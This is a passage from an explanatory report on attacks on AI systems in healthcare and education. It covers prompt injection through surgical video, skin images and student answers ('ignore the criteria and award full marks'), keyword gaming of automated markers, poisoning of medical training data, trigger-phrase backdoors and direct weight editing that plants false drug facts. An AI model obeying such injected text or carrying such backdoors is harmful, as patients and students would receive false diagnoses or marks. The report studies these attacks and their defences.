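Video gives an attacker more choices, because the text can appear throughout the recording or only for an instant. *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (Zhang, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) used 100 short clips, most of them 30 seconds long, and eight tasks. Three tasks were to spot a gauze sponge, a needle or a specimen bag in the patient's abdomen. The others were to detect bleeding, find polyps in the colon, name the phase of an operation, rate the surgeon's skill, and judge whether the surgeon had exposed the anatomy clearly enough to remove a gallbladder safely.

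The injected text appeared in a small box in the top right corner that looked like the output of another monitoring system and gave a false result. In a separate test, the researchers put a false statement in the typed request. The figures below are the share of correct answers across all tasks, from 0 to 1.

| Model | No attack | Text in request | First frame only | Last frame only | First half of clip | Whole clip |
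|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| o4-mini-high | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Qwen 2.5-VL | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.59 | 0.26 | 0.16 |

Altering more frames lowered accuracy further, but a single frame was sometimes enough. Altering only the last of the 750 frames in a 30-second clip cut the accuracy of OpenAI's o4-mini-high from 0.65 to 0.39. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most resistant, and its output occasionally noted that the box did not match the video. Safeguards also varied by type of image. Clusmann and colleagues had to leave out Gemini 1.5 because it would not process radiology images, whereas the version that Zhang and colleagues used processed every surgical clip.

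In the main test, the correct answer in the sponge, needle, bag, polyp and bleeding tasks was always yes, so a model that tended to say yes would look accurate. To address this for bleeding, the researchers added ten clips without any. On clips with bleeding, a box containing a false denial reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 100% to 77% and that of Qwen 2.5-VL, from the Chinese company Alibaba, from 100% to 42%. On clips without bleeding, a box containing a false report of it reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 90% to 67% and Qwen's from 70% to 3%. An attacker could use the same method to hide an emergency or to invent one. A false alarm is less dangerous than a missed haemorrhage, but a surgical team that gets many false alarms will start to ignore them.

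The researchers also disguised the text as a routine readout from the surgical equipment, such as gas flow. With real bleeding on screen, o4-mini-high was right 50% of the time, the same as with the ordinary box. The disguise worked less well on the two Gemini models, which still scored 90% and 93%. Each percentage comes from ten clips with three runs each, so small differences mean little.

### Step-by-step reasoning as a check

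A doctor might hope to catch a manipulated answer by reading the model's written reasoning. Zhang and colleagues tested this on the ten clips with bleeding. They told each model to assess the fluid's colour, whether it was flowing, where it came from and how much there was, and then decide whether the patient was bleeding. Without an attack, both Gemini models got all four steps and the verdict right every time.

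With the false box on screen, the models got the reasoning steps wrong as well as the verdict. o4-mini-high assessed flow correctly in 37% of answers and quantity in 33%, and its verdict was right in 37%. Gemini 2.5 Pro got the steps right in 73% to 90% of answers and the verdict in 77%. A doctor who read the reasoning would often have found a coherent account of a scene without blood. Writing out the steps did not reliably make the models more resistant. Compared with answering directly under the same attack, it raised Qwen's accuracy from 42% to 67% but lowered o4-mini-high's from 50% to 37%.

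Zhang and colleagues conclude that the injected text disrupts the model's perception of the scene before it reaches a decision. The model could instead take its verdict from the text and then write observations to match. The experiment cannot distinguish these explanations because the researchers saw only the written steps. In either case, the written reasoning is not an independent check on the answer, because the injected text influenced both.

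The reasoning may still be useful. The researchers suggest an automatic monitor that raises an alert when the reasoning steps contradict the verdict. Under attack, 87% of Qwen's answers gave the correct colour and 67% gave the correct verdict, so at least 20% identified the red colour but reported no bleeding. A monitor could flag those cases, but it would need careful tuning because red is common inside an abdomen.

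### What has improved since

All eight models in these two studies are out of date, and developers now routinely measure prompt injection and publish the results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. VentureBeat reported figures from the card for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attack attempts succeeded. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without the extra safeguards and 57.1% with them. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, at least one of 200 would almost certainly succeed, so some scenarios must have been much harder to attack than others.

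Later models did better in relative terms. Anthropic reported in June that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a prompt-injection benchmark by Gray Swan, a security company. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model so far on an external benchmark of indirect injection. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol. These are real gains for software agents, but they are little evidence of how well models resist instructions hidden in scans. Anthropic's tests cover coding, computer use and web browsing, where an attack typically tries to make the model do something its user did not ask for.

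Planted false information may mislead even models that resist planted commands. Güler, Kraus and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Dermato-Oncology*, tested Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 in April 2026 on 52 close-up images of skin lesions, half of them melanomas. They added a one-word wrong diagnosis to a corner of the image, to the file's metadata (descriptive information stored with the picture), or to both. Accuracy fell from 58–62% to 0–2%. The fall was about the same in all three versions, including the one that changed only the metadata.

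Güler and colleagues acknowledge that this was a worst case, because the attacker knew the true diagnosis of every lesion. The models also performed poorly without an attack. Guessing gives 50% on a balanced sample, and Gemini 3.1 Pro missed 22 of the 26 melanomas even in unaltered images. Labels on medical images are usually correct, so it is reasonable for a model that can barely tell the lesions apart to rely on them when it has to choose an answer, but a safer system would report that the label and the picture disagree.

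Confidence and consistency, two common signs of reliability, were also misleading. GPT-5.4's average confidence in its own answers rose from 72 to 82 out of 100 when the false word was in both places. Without an attack, the models contradicted themselves on 15% to 25% of images when asked the same question three times. With the false word present, they gave the same wrong answer all three times in at least 98% of cases. A hospital that repeated each question and trusted consistent answers would therefore have been more likely to trust answers from manipulated images than from unaltered ones.

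### Who could alter the image

Clusmann and colleagues describe an outside radiology practice sending images on an unprotected disc or through a server to a hospital, which then sends them to the company that runs the model. Somebody could add text to the images at any of these stages, and a malicious browser extension could change what a doctor uploads. For surgical video, Zhang and colleagues consider the connection between the endoscopy unit and the model the most likely target, especially if the model runs in the cloud. An attacker could alter only the copy of the video that goes to the model, so the surgeon might see nothing unusual.

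But an attacker who controls that connection could more simply freeze the video or change the model's answer on its way back. Prompt injection is most useful to people who can supply an image but cannot get into the hospital's network, such as a patient, a referring clinic or an employee of a scanning company. The dishonest dermatologist could also use it if an insurer checked claims with a vision-language model, because a few faint words in an image could replace the carefully calculated noise of 2018.

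Some of these errors can occur without an attacker. Güler and colleagues note that the input may include a diagnosis left on a teaching slide, a label added when a hospital exports images from its archive, or a descriptive file name. They did not measure how often this happens, but any such text could influence a diagnosis that the model should base on the image.

All the attacks in these studies were simulated, and none of the studies documents harm to a patient. Zhang and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that there was still little evidence about how common such attacks are or what effect they have. Opportunities for such attacks are growing, however. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* (Patil, Karabacak and colleagues, 2026) describes language models that draft notes and messages and pull information from patients' charts inside Epic, the leading US electronic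 health record system. Much medical use of language models happens outside hospitals, when patients consult consumer chatbots.

### Keeping instructions apart from images

The most direct remedy is to clean the input. Güler and colleagues recommend deleting metadata and detecting text on images before the model processes them, and Zhang and colleagues propose similar checks on video frames, but neither team tested its proposal. Metadata is easy to delete if the model doesn't need it, but text in the image is harder to remove because scans legitimately carry names, measurements and markers for left and right. A hospital could cover all the text, rerun the model, and send the case to a doctor if the answer changes.

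To help reveal later changes to an image, Finlayson and colleagues suggested in 2019 that the device compute a hash, a short digital fingerprint of the file, at the moment of capture. If the file that reaches the model has a different hash, it has been changed. Harmless changes such as resizing also alter the hash, so the hospital would need to record every processing step. The method also fails when the tampering happens before capture. In their 2018 paper, Finlayson and colleagues imagined an eye doctor sticking an adversarial patch on the camera lens, which would give the manipulated image a valid hash.

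Developers can also train the model to give the hospital's instructions priority over anything it finds in an image. This makes attacks less likely to succeed but still depends on learned behaviour. A stricter design uses two components. One model reads the untrusted image and can only fill in fixed fields, such as "lesion: yes or no". A second component, which never sees the image, decides what to do with the result. Hidden text then cannot make the system email a patient's records to a stranger, because the model that reads the text cannot send email. The text can still make that model enter "no" when there is a lesion, which is enough for an attacker who wants a wrong diagnosis.

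Unlike the other attacks on opaque models, prompt injection works because the model takes free-form instructions and untrusted material in the same input, so making the model more readable would not remove the weakness. A risk calculator that accepts only age and blood pressure cannot be given an instruction, whether or not anyone can read its formula. The classifiers of 2018 were opaque and easy to fool with noise, but they could not follow written instructions either. Opacity does help to hide the attack, since nobody can tell whether the model reported "no tumour" because of how the liver looked or because of text in the corner of the image. For a narrow task such as sorting moles, a hospital can avoid the problem by using a specialised classifier, which is also substantially more accurate, according to Güler and colleagues.

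### What device regulators ask

Regulators in the US and the EU cover these attacks mostly through general security rules. Since 2023, US law has required makers of medical devices that can connect to the internet to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a plan for finding and fixing security flaws, along with a list of the device's software components. In draft guidance on devices that use AI, published in January 2025, the FDA asks manufacturers to consider threats such as data poisoning, model theft and evasion. Prompt injection through an image fits under evasion.

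The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to build information security into their software and to specify protection against unauthorised access. The EU's AI Act classes many medical devices as high-risk systems. For these systems, Article 15 also requires measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, model poisoning and inputs designed to make a model err. This requirement does not yet apply to medical devices.

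Protection against unauthorised access does little against prompt injection, because the image often comes from an authorised sender by the normal route. A manufacturer would have to test the model with manipulated images, and Zhang and colleagues want regulators to make such testing compulsory before a device goes on sale. Such a rule would cover only products that their makers intend for medical use. The models in all three image studies were general-purpose products, and a doctor or patient can upload a scan to one today even though no device regulator has examined the model.

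## Education: automated marking and the students who game it

Students can manipulate an automated marker more easily than most attackers can manipulate other models, because they write its input themselves and need no access to a network or camera. Most have only black-box access, meaning that they submit an answer and receive a mark. Some of the markers they have fooled used very simple rules, so these cases also help to test whether opacity causes the weakness.

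### Nonsense essays with top marks

Computers have marked essays since the 1960s, mostly by counting features that tend to go with good writing. *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* (Perelman, 2020) traces the idea to Ellis Page, who noted that a computer could not judge whether a writer's words were apt but could count how many were missing from a list of common words. E-rater, marking software from the US company Educational Testing Service (ETS), used the rarity and length of words as proxies for vocabulary, and the number and length of paragraphs as proxies for organisation and development. Like the linear image recogniser in the defence case, it adds up weighted features. ETS sets the weights so that the totals match human marks on past essays as closely as possible.

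Automated marking that relies on a proxy for a skill fails once students learn to produce the proxy without the skill. Perelman, who had directed writing programmes at MIT, set out to show this in 2014 with three undergraduates. They built the BABEL generator in four weeks, using a description of e-rater that ETS researchers had published. The generator turns one to three keywords into a meaningless essay full of rare words. One essay that scored 6 out of 6 included the claim that "theatre constitutes both a generous atelier and a scrofulous contradiction".

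Perelman submitted 38 of these essays to ETS's practice site for the GRE, a test for applicants to graduate school. All scored at least 4, and 16 got the top mark of 6. Length evidently helped, since 14 of those 16 had 950 to 999 words, close to the site's limit of 1,000.

ETS researchers Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018) confirmed the weakness on a much larger scale in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*. They generated 106,239 BABEL essays, and e-rater gave most of them a 4 or 5. They then trained a detector that distinguished BABEL essays from real ones without error in 41,260 test cases. It also flagged fewer than 100 of 434,656 essays from real exams, and human markers had already rejected nearly all of those or given them the lowest mark.

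Perelman objects that the detector is unnecessary because no candidate can run BABEL in an exam hall. But candidates could still memorise long words and pad their paragraphs, and the evidence on whether this raises their marks is mixed. In an earlier ETS experiment that Cahill and colleagues describe, researchers replaced up to 5% of the words in GRE essays with longer, rarer synonyms, and between 80% and 90% of the essays kept the same mark. However, e-rater marked GRE essays from mainland China more than half a point higher, on average, than human markers did. ETS researchers suggested this might be because coaching schools teach students to memorise long passages of well-formed text.

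### Full marks for a list of words

Pupils found a cruder weakness in Edgenuity, an online teaching platform that more than 20,000 US schools used in 2020. Dana Simmons, a historian at the University of California, noticed that her 12-year-old son had received 50% for a history assignment less than a second after submitting it. According to Fox Business' *Students outwit remote-learning algorithm to boost grades*, she studied the correct answers the platform revealed after each assignment and concluded that it was searching for keywords. Her son began writing two sentences followed by a jumble of relevant words, and got 100% every time.

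Edgenuity's website described the rule. For some questions, an answer with no keywords earned 0% and an answer with at least one earned 100%, as The Independent's *Students uncover method to manipulate AI grading algorithm* reported. For others, the mark depended on how many keywords the answer contained. Suppose the question is "Why did wages rise in England after the plague of 1348?" and the keywords are plague, wages, labour, shortage and peasants. An invented marker that follows these rules would give the following results:

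| Answer | Keywords found | Mark at 20 points per keyword | Mark if one keyword is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| "So many people died that landowners had to compete for the workers who were left." | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Plague wages labour shortage peasants Church trade" | 5 | 100 | 100 |
| "The plague ended a shortage of labour, so peasants' wages fell." | 5 | 100 | 100 |
| The question, copied out | 2 | 40 | 100 |

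The only good answer gets no marks, while a list of words and a false statement both get full marks. Privacy International's *Students and parents learn to game Edgenuity algorithmic grading system* describes how some pupils got perfect scores by pasting the question into the answer box, and the last row suggests why this worked. Short answers were only a small part of pupils' work, and Edgenuity replied that its scores were meant to guide teachers, not replace their marking, according to the education blog Curmudgucation's *A Seventh Grader Kicks Edgenuity's Dumb Robograding Butt* (2020). Teachers could override the scores but apparently seldom did.

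Anyone who read the marking rule could see that a list of words would earn full marks, so opacity did not cause this weakness. But teachers had no reason to look, because a score of 100% gave no sign that the answer was nonsense.

### Instructions addressed to the marker

A language model would probably give the first answer in the table a good mark, because its marking does not depend on exact words. However, students can attack it through prompt injection, by writing instructions into their answers. In *Too Easily Fooled?* (2025), researchers hid white text in PDF files that contained simple true-or-false and multiple-choice questions. In some cases the models consistently gave the wrong answer specified in the hidden text.

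Li, Filippov and colleagues (2026), in *Important You should give me full credits!*, tested attacks that a student could realistically use in an exam. They assumed the student did not know the marking criteria or the model and had not seen the questions in advance, and so had to add the same text to every answer. They tested the attacks on five models used as markers, with 100 real student answers to each of 30 questions in four subjects.

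In the simplest attack, a person wrote an instruction, such as to ignore the criteria and award full marks. In the second attack, another language model wrote the instruction and refined it by watching how the marks changed. The third added 32 invented examples of marked answers, all with full marks, to make generous marking look normal. Averaged over all attacks and models, 56.9% of attempts raised the mark.

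The models differed widely in how vulnerable they were. The handwritten instruction raised every mark given by the small open model Llama-3.1-8B, by an average of 40% to 83% of the available marks depending on the set of questions. It raised 84% to 91% of the marks given by Gemini 3 Flash. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted both kinds of instruction in more than 90% of cases but was vulnerable to the invented examples. Any rise counted as a success, so a few successes may be ordinary variation between two markings of the same answer.

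A separate detector, PIGuard, helped more than warning the model about manipulation. With PIGuard, the handwritten instruction succeeded in 1% to 22% of cases, depending on the marker, and the invented examples succeeded in 15% to 23%. These figures assume that the school can restore the original mark whenever the detector flags an answer.

Detection can also lead to false accusations. In the handwritten attack test, PIGuard flagged about 0.4% of honest answers, a rate inferred from the published figures. If 100 of 10,000 exam answers contained such an instruction, it would catch about 94 of them and also flag nearly 40 honest ones. A school should therefore treat a flag as a reason to read the answer, not as proof of cheating.

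In *GradingAttack*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) attacked seven open models and rated each attack partly on how little it changed the marker's overall accuracy. A school that monitored only average accuracy could miss an attack that wrongly raised some marks and lowered others. The experiment is further from a real classroom, though, because four of its five datasets contain no student answers.

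The best evidence from a national exam comes from Estonia. In *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP*, Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI and Google models to mark about 1,500 essays from trial exams. The models' marks tended to fall within the range given by human markers. But when the researchers planted instructions in essays, the marks rose by an average of 6.43 points out of 27.

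Automated marks already count towards some test results. PTE Academic, an English test, is scored entirely by machine, and when Perelman wrote, e-rater normally supplied half of each GRE writing mark. E-rater calculates a weighted sum of features, so it cannot follow an instruction planted in an essay. It is less clear how many schools let a language model decide a final grade. Estonia plans to introduce electronic exams for 15- and 16-year-olds in 2027, but Karjus and colleagues propose using language models only to help human markers. The EU's AI Act classes systems that evaluate learning outcomes as high-risk, and Karjus and colleagues conclude that EU countries cannot fully automate high-stakes marking without meaningful human control.

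### The A-level algorithm of 2020

Nobody attacked England's A-level algorithm, one of Tallam's two case studies. A-levels are the exams that most English students take at 18 to get into university. After the government cancelled the exams in March 2020, the regulator, Ofqual, asked teachers for the grade each student would probably have achieved and for a ranking of the students in each subject. The teachers' grades were optimistic and would have raised the share of A*s, the top grade, from 7.7% in 2019 to 13.9%, according to the executive summary of Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020).

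Ofqual therefore calculated how many of each grade a school should get and used the ranking to decide who got them. For each grade, the formula was

P = c + r × (q − p)

Here c is the share of the school's earlier students who achieved that grade or better in the subject. To adjust for stronger or weaker classes, Ofqual used a national table of how exam results at 16 relate to A-level grades to predict this share for the earlier classes (p) and for the class of 2020 (q). r is the proportion of students whose earlier exam results Ofqual could find, in the earlier classes or the class of 2020, whichever is lower.

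Ofqual's full interim report works through an example with 35 students. In earlier years, 42.7% of the school's students had got a B or better. Using the national table, Ofqual predicted 38.3% for those classes and 43.7% for the new one, and r was 0.89. P is therefore 42.7 + 0.89 × (43.7 − 38.3), or about 47.5%, which is 16.6 of the 35 students. Ofqual rounded this to 17, so the student ranked 17th got a B and the one ranked 18th got a C, even if the teacher had predicted a B for both. The student ranked last got a U, a fail. Finally, Ofqual shifted the grade boundaries slightly to match its national predictions.

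Ofqual treated small classes differently because a few past results are a poor guide to how the next group will do. It measured class size as the harmonic mean of the number of students in 2020 and the total number from earlier years in the data. This type of average is closer to the smaller number. Ofqual used the teachers' grades if the mean was below 5, only the formula if it was above 15, and a blend of the two in between. With 8 students in 2020 and 24 in earlier years, the mean is 12, so the teachers' grades had a weight of 30%.

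This rule made statistical sense, but it preserved teachers' optimistic grades mainly in schools with small classes. According to counts in Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020), about 8.3% of A-level entries at independent (mostly fee-paying) schools came from small groups, compared with 0.6% at sixth-form colleges (large and mostly state-funded). The share of grades at A or above rose by 5.4 percentage points at independent schools and by 0.2 at sixth-form colleges. Ofqual nevertheless found no evidence of systematic bias against students from disadvantaged backgrounds.

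Results came out on 13 August. Of 718,276 calculated grades, 39.1% were lower than the teacher's grade, 58.7% matched it and 2.2% were higher. Four days later, after a public outcry, Ofqual announced that each student would receive the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated one. As a result, 97.8% of final grades equalled the teacher's, and the share at A or above was 12.9 percentage points higher than in 2019.

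Ofqual published the full method only on results day, but the general principle was known earlier and critics had objected to it. Correspondence in Schools Week's *John Dickens – email search results* (2021), a freedom-of-information release, warned before the results that relying on schools' past performance would entrench inequality and penalise improving schools. With the formula, critics could have supported that objection with specific cases. FFT Education Datalab, a research group quoted by The Independent, described a class of 27 in which the model predicted a U for 2.3% of students, or about 0.6 of a student, and one student was given a U.

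If Ofqual had published its model, outsiders could also have questioned its accuracy tests. Ofqual reported that its predictions were about as reliable as normal marking, but that result relied on the assumption that teachers had ranked their students correctly. The arithmetic would fit in a spreadsheet, so the model was opaque only because Ofqual kept it secret.

### Should examiners publish how they mark?

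Publication helped outsiders find faults in e-rater, and pupils could learn from Edgenuity's help page how to get full marks. But secrecy would not have protected Edgenuity for long, since the Simmons family could work out the rule from marks and model answers. The student in Li, Filippov and colleagues' experiment knew even less and still succeeded in more than half of attempts. Secrecy also kept Perelman from trying BABEL on the automated marker of another testing company, Pearson, which refused him access.

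Partial secrecy also favours students who can pay for inside knowledge. Perelman argues that coaching companies know which features e-rater rewards, while poorer candidates believe ETS's statement that the test mainly rewards critical thinking. Simmons made a similar point about her son, whose parents have graduate degrees and an interest in technology.

Withholding feedback may give some protection. Li, Filippov and colleagues found that automatically refined attacks worked less well than handwritten ones. They attribute this to the lack of explanations, because a mark alone does not show why an attempt failed. However, withholding feedback also prevents honest students from seeing why they lost marks.

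The danger of publishing a marking rule depends mainly on whether students can easily produce what it measures without the skill being tested. A maths teacher can announce that marks are for correct working, because the easiest way to produce correct working is usually to do the maths. But a rule that rewards keywords becomes useless once pupils know it. Publication can also remove a motive to cheat. Ofqual worried that schools might rank private candidates, who study elsewhere, below their own students to protect their own students' grades. While schools were still preparing their rankings, Ofqual announced that private candidates would not affect anyone else's result.

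Announcing the small-class rule before schools submitted their grades would have been riskier, because teachers could have inflated grades they knew would stand. But schools submitted everything in early June, and Ofqual had been testing models since April. It could have published the method in June or July, when teachers could no longer exploit it and there was still time to correct it. An annual exam doesn't have this option, because a rule published this year will help next year's candidates.

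### Second markers, appeals and audits

The GRE's main safeguard was a human marker alongside e-rater. If their marks were close, the candidate received the average. If not, a second human's mark replaced e-rater's. This safeguard would catch a BABEL essay, which any human would mark far lower than e-rater does. It is weaker against modest padding. If the human gives a padded essay 4, e-rater gives it 5, and the rule treats those marks as close, the candidate receives 4.5, half a point more than the human gave.

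Human markers are also inconsistent. Two people mark each Estonian upper-secondary essay without seeing each other's marks, and a third steps in if the marks differ by more than 30%. Karjus and colleagues report that a third marker was needed for 5.5% of 7,220 essays in 2023 and 8.5% of 7,672 in 2024. The mark was raised in 51% of 69 appeals in 2023 and 60% of 96 appeals in 2024. Students who appeal probably have stronger cases than most, so these rates are weak evidence about the other essays, but they show that appeals correct real errors.

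Appeals cannot deal with gaming, however, because nobody appeals against a mark that is too high. To catch it, a school needs to check some work that nobody has complained about. None of the studies above tested random audits, but a calculation suggests that they could deter repeated cheating. If a teacher re-marks a random 5% of assignments, a pupil who cheats on 20 assignments has a 64% chance of having at least one of them checked (1 − 0.95²⁰). The teacher should mark the work before seeing the machine's score and then compare the two, because an unexplained gap can reveal tricks that a human reader cannot see, such as white text on a white page.

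## Healthcare: false medical information planted in training data

False text planted in a model's training data may affect everyone who later uses the model, whereas an instruction planted in a student's essay affects one mark. Microsoft's abusive chatbot Tay is a doubtful example of data poisoning, though it is the one usually given. Some of its worst posts involved no learning, because users had found that Tay would repeat whatever followed the words "repeat after me". Others were its own replies. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack that exploited a weakness in the system, but it never published a detailed technical account, so outsiders can't tell how much of the abuse Tay had learned.

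### Who writes the training data

Training software has a language model predict each token (a word or part of a word) in a passage from the tokens before it. It then adjusts the model's parameters to make the actual token slightly more likely, whether the passage is true or false. A web page stating that insulin treats low blood sugar makes the model slightly more likely to repeat that error, and pages stating the opposite make it less likely to do so. A false claim should therefore have the most effect when the training data contains few true statements on the same subject, such as an obscure drug.

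Much AI training text comes from places where anyone can write. Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, studied the Pile, a widely used public collection of training text. They classed seven of its 22 sources as vulnerable to planted misinformation, including raw web pages, YouTube subtitles and the code-sharing site GitHub. Most of the medical content came from PubMed, the US National Library of Medicine's collection of research papers, but web pages supplied a significant part. According to NYU Langone, the hospital system where the team works, the researchers showed how to hide a fake article in a web page's code, where visitors wouldn't see it but a program collecting training text would.

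The team counted Wikipedia as a safe source because its editors remove most vandalism. But an attacker may be able to make a false edit just before a developer copies the site, leaving editors little time to remove it. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that such an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens. Those tokens would make up about 0.27% of Dolma, another common training collection.

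Nobody can check all this training text by reading it. Souly and colleagues trained one of their models, which is small by current standards, on 260 billion tokens. If a token is about three-quarters of a word, a person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need almost 1,500 years to finish.

### Two thousand fake articles about vaccines

Alber and colleagues tested how much false text it takes to make a model's medical answers more dangerous. They chose 20 topics each in general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. They had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 write 5,000 fake research articles on each of 10 topics per field, and kept the other 10 for comparison. The articles contradicted accepted medical practice but sounded like ordinary research. OpenAI's safeguards did not stop the model from writing them, and 50,000 articles cost less than $100.

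The researchers trained seven models of 1.3 billion parameters from scratch on 31.4 billion tokens each. One was trained only on the normal data. For each of the other six, fake articles on one of the three fields replaced either 0.5% or 1% of the training tokens. The articles averaged 600 tokens, so these shares were large enough that each article must have appeared about five times in training at 0.5% and ten times at 1%.

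To measure the damage, the team gave the models short openings, such as the name of a treatment followed by the word "risks", and had them continue the text. Clinicians read hundreds of these passages and judged whether they could harm a patient. The poisoned models produced more harmful text on the targeted topics. TechSpot reported that they also did so on medical topics that the fake articles did not cover.

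The team then planted less misinformation, this time about vaccines, in the training data of larger models, which had 4 billion parameters and were trained on about 100 billion tokens. Tangermann, in *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI’s Training Data Is Misinformation*, quotes the best-known result, that replacing one million tokens, or 0.001% of the total, increased harmful content by 4.8%. This took 2,000 articles, which cost $5 to generate. The increase is almost certainly in percentage points, since a review of a few hundred passages could not have detected a relative change that small.

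The result for this smallest dose is the least certain in the study. A summary for doctors by Carew gives a p-value of 0.038, meaning a difference at least this large would occur about 4% of the time even if the fake articles had no effect. Carew also notes that the team used only one training collection. The experiment shows that a tiny share of false text can probably do harm, but it does not establish 0.001% as a precise threshold.

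### Why exam questions missed the damage

The poisoned models did about as well as the clean ones on five standard medical tests. The tests contain about 6,500 questions in total, many from medical exams, and each question has a fixed set of possible answers. The software calculates the probability the model gives each option and takes the most probable one as the model's answer.

A test like this can miss poisoning for several reasons. Few of the questions concern any particular poisoned topic, so a model that got all of those wrong would lose little of its total score. Multiple-choice questions also don't test what a model writes freely, and in a paragraph about a vaccine it can introduce a false risk that none of the options mention. The models' size may have mattered too, because language models this small often do little better than guessing on medical exams, which leaves their scores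 little room to fall.

A hospital could write its own free-text questions and have clinicians judge the answers, as the researchers did. But the researchers knew which topics to ask about, whereas a hospital would have to cover thousands of drugs and diseases and repeat the tests whenever the supplier updated the model.

### 250 documents, whatever the size of the model

Alber and colleagues assumed that an attacker has to poison a fixed share of the training data, and so estimated that a similar attack on Meta's Llama 2, with 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens, would take 40,000 articles. Under this assumption, larger models would be harder to poison because they train on more text. Souly and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, tested the assumption and found that it did not hold for the attack they studied.

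The researchers trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training data. Every poisoned document began with an extract from an ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. These documents were meant to create a backdoor that made the model write gibberish after the trigger. The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, and counted a rise of more than 50 after the trigger as a successful attack.

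With 100 documents the attack failed. With 250 it worked on models of every size, and perplexity rose by more than 200. The documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. The main experiments used about 20 training tokens per parameter, or 12 billion tokens for the smallest model and 260 billion for the largest. The poisoned shares were therefore

420,000 / 12,000,000,000 = 0.0035%

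420,000 / 260,000,000,000 = 0.00016%

or about one token in 29,000 and one in 620,000. The largest model saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not dilute the attack. One likely reason is that larger models learn more from each example. The trigger may matter as well, because almost no clean text contains it and so nothing in the rest of the data contradicts the lesson. False claims about vaccines have to compete with many true ones, so the figure of 250 may not apply to the kind of misinformation that Alber and colleagues planted.

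Gibberish is a simple behaviour that a doctor would notice immediately. Souly and colleagues also tested a trigger that made a model switch from English to German, and again the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the training data. They tested more dangerous behaviour only in fine-tuning, where they taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the number of poisoned examples needed. They found similar results when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service.

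The study did not test models above 13 billion parameters, or backdoors that make a model take harmful actions in particular circumstances. It also did not test whether a backdoor planted in the original training data would survive the safety training that developers carry out before release. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor, and earlier studies of how well backdoors persist have had conflicting results. The researchers say they have not demonstrated a complete attack.

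### Editing a fact inside the model

An attacker who has a copy of the model can alter its weights (parameters) directly, without touching the training data. Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024) did this in *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* by changing 1.1% of a model's weights. Their method relies on earlier research suggesting that language models store many facts in particular layers, which work rather like a lookup table. The word "insulin", for example, produces a list of numbers k, the key. The layer multiplies k by a table of weights W to get another list v, the value, which steers the model towards "high blood sugar".

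The attacker first searches for a value v′ that steers the model towards "low blood sugar" instead, and then replaces W with

W′ = W + (v′ − Wk) uᵀ / (uᵀk), where u = C⁻¹k

C describes how keys vary together. Applying the new table to the key for insulin cancels the fraction and gives exactly v′. For any other key, the change is proportional to that key's overlap with u, so unrelated facts stay almost the same.

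Han and colleagues tested the method on 1,025 biomedical facts. After the edits, the correct completion became less likely and the false one much more likely, even when the researchers rephrased the prompt. The errors also spread to related questions. After one edit, GPT-J described nitroprusside, a drug that lowers blood pressure, as a treatment for high blood sugar in several contexts. Perplexity on ordinary text did not change, so a general check of the model's language would not have detected the edits.

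In another test, the researchers wrote false statements related to 1,048 questions from the US medical licensing exam and edited Llama-3 8B to reflect them. The edit changed the model's answers to 36% of the questions. Exam questions can therefore expose tampering if they cover the altered facts and the hospital has an untampered copy for comparison, but a real attack is unlikely to meet both conditions. All the models tested had fewer than 10 billion parameters, and Han and colleagues caution that larger ones may behave differently.

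This attack complicates the argument that opacity makes models insecure. Researchers had to understand part of the network before they could edit it this precisely, so progress in interpreting models also helped attackers. But most hospitals can't interpret the model, and a pharmacist could not simply find and correct the false fact about insulin, because the edit spread it across a large table of numbers.

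Hospitals can introduce poisoned data when they fine-tune a model on their own records. In *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks*, Das, Tariq and colleagues (2024) worked with BioGPT, a small medical language model, and a version of it fine-tuned on 65,000 notes about breast cancer patients. They tried both poisoned examples and direct editing of the model's parameters. One aim was to make the model suggest mesna, which is not a painkiller, instead of Tylenol for pain. Poisoned examples produced more fluent answers than editing did. Han and colleagues found editing better, but they measured how reliably and precisely each method changed a fact. An attacker's choice may depend mostly on access, since editing requires access to the parameters and poisoning requires only a way to add text to the training data.

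### Records and filters

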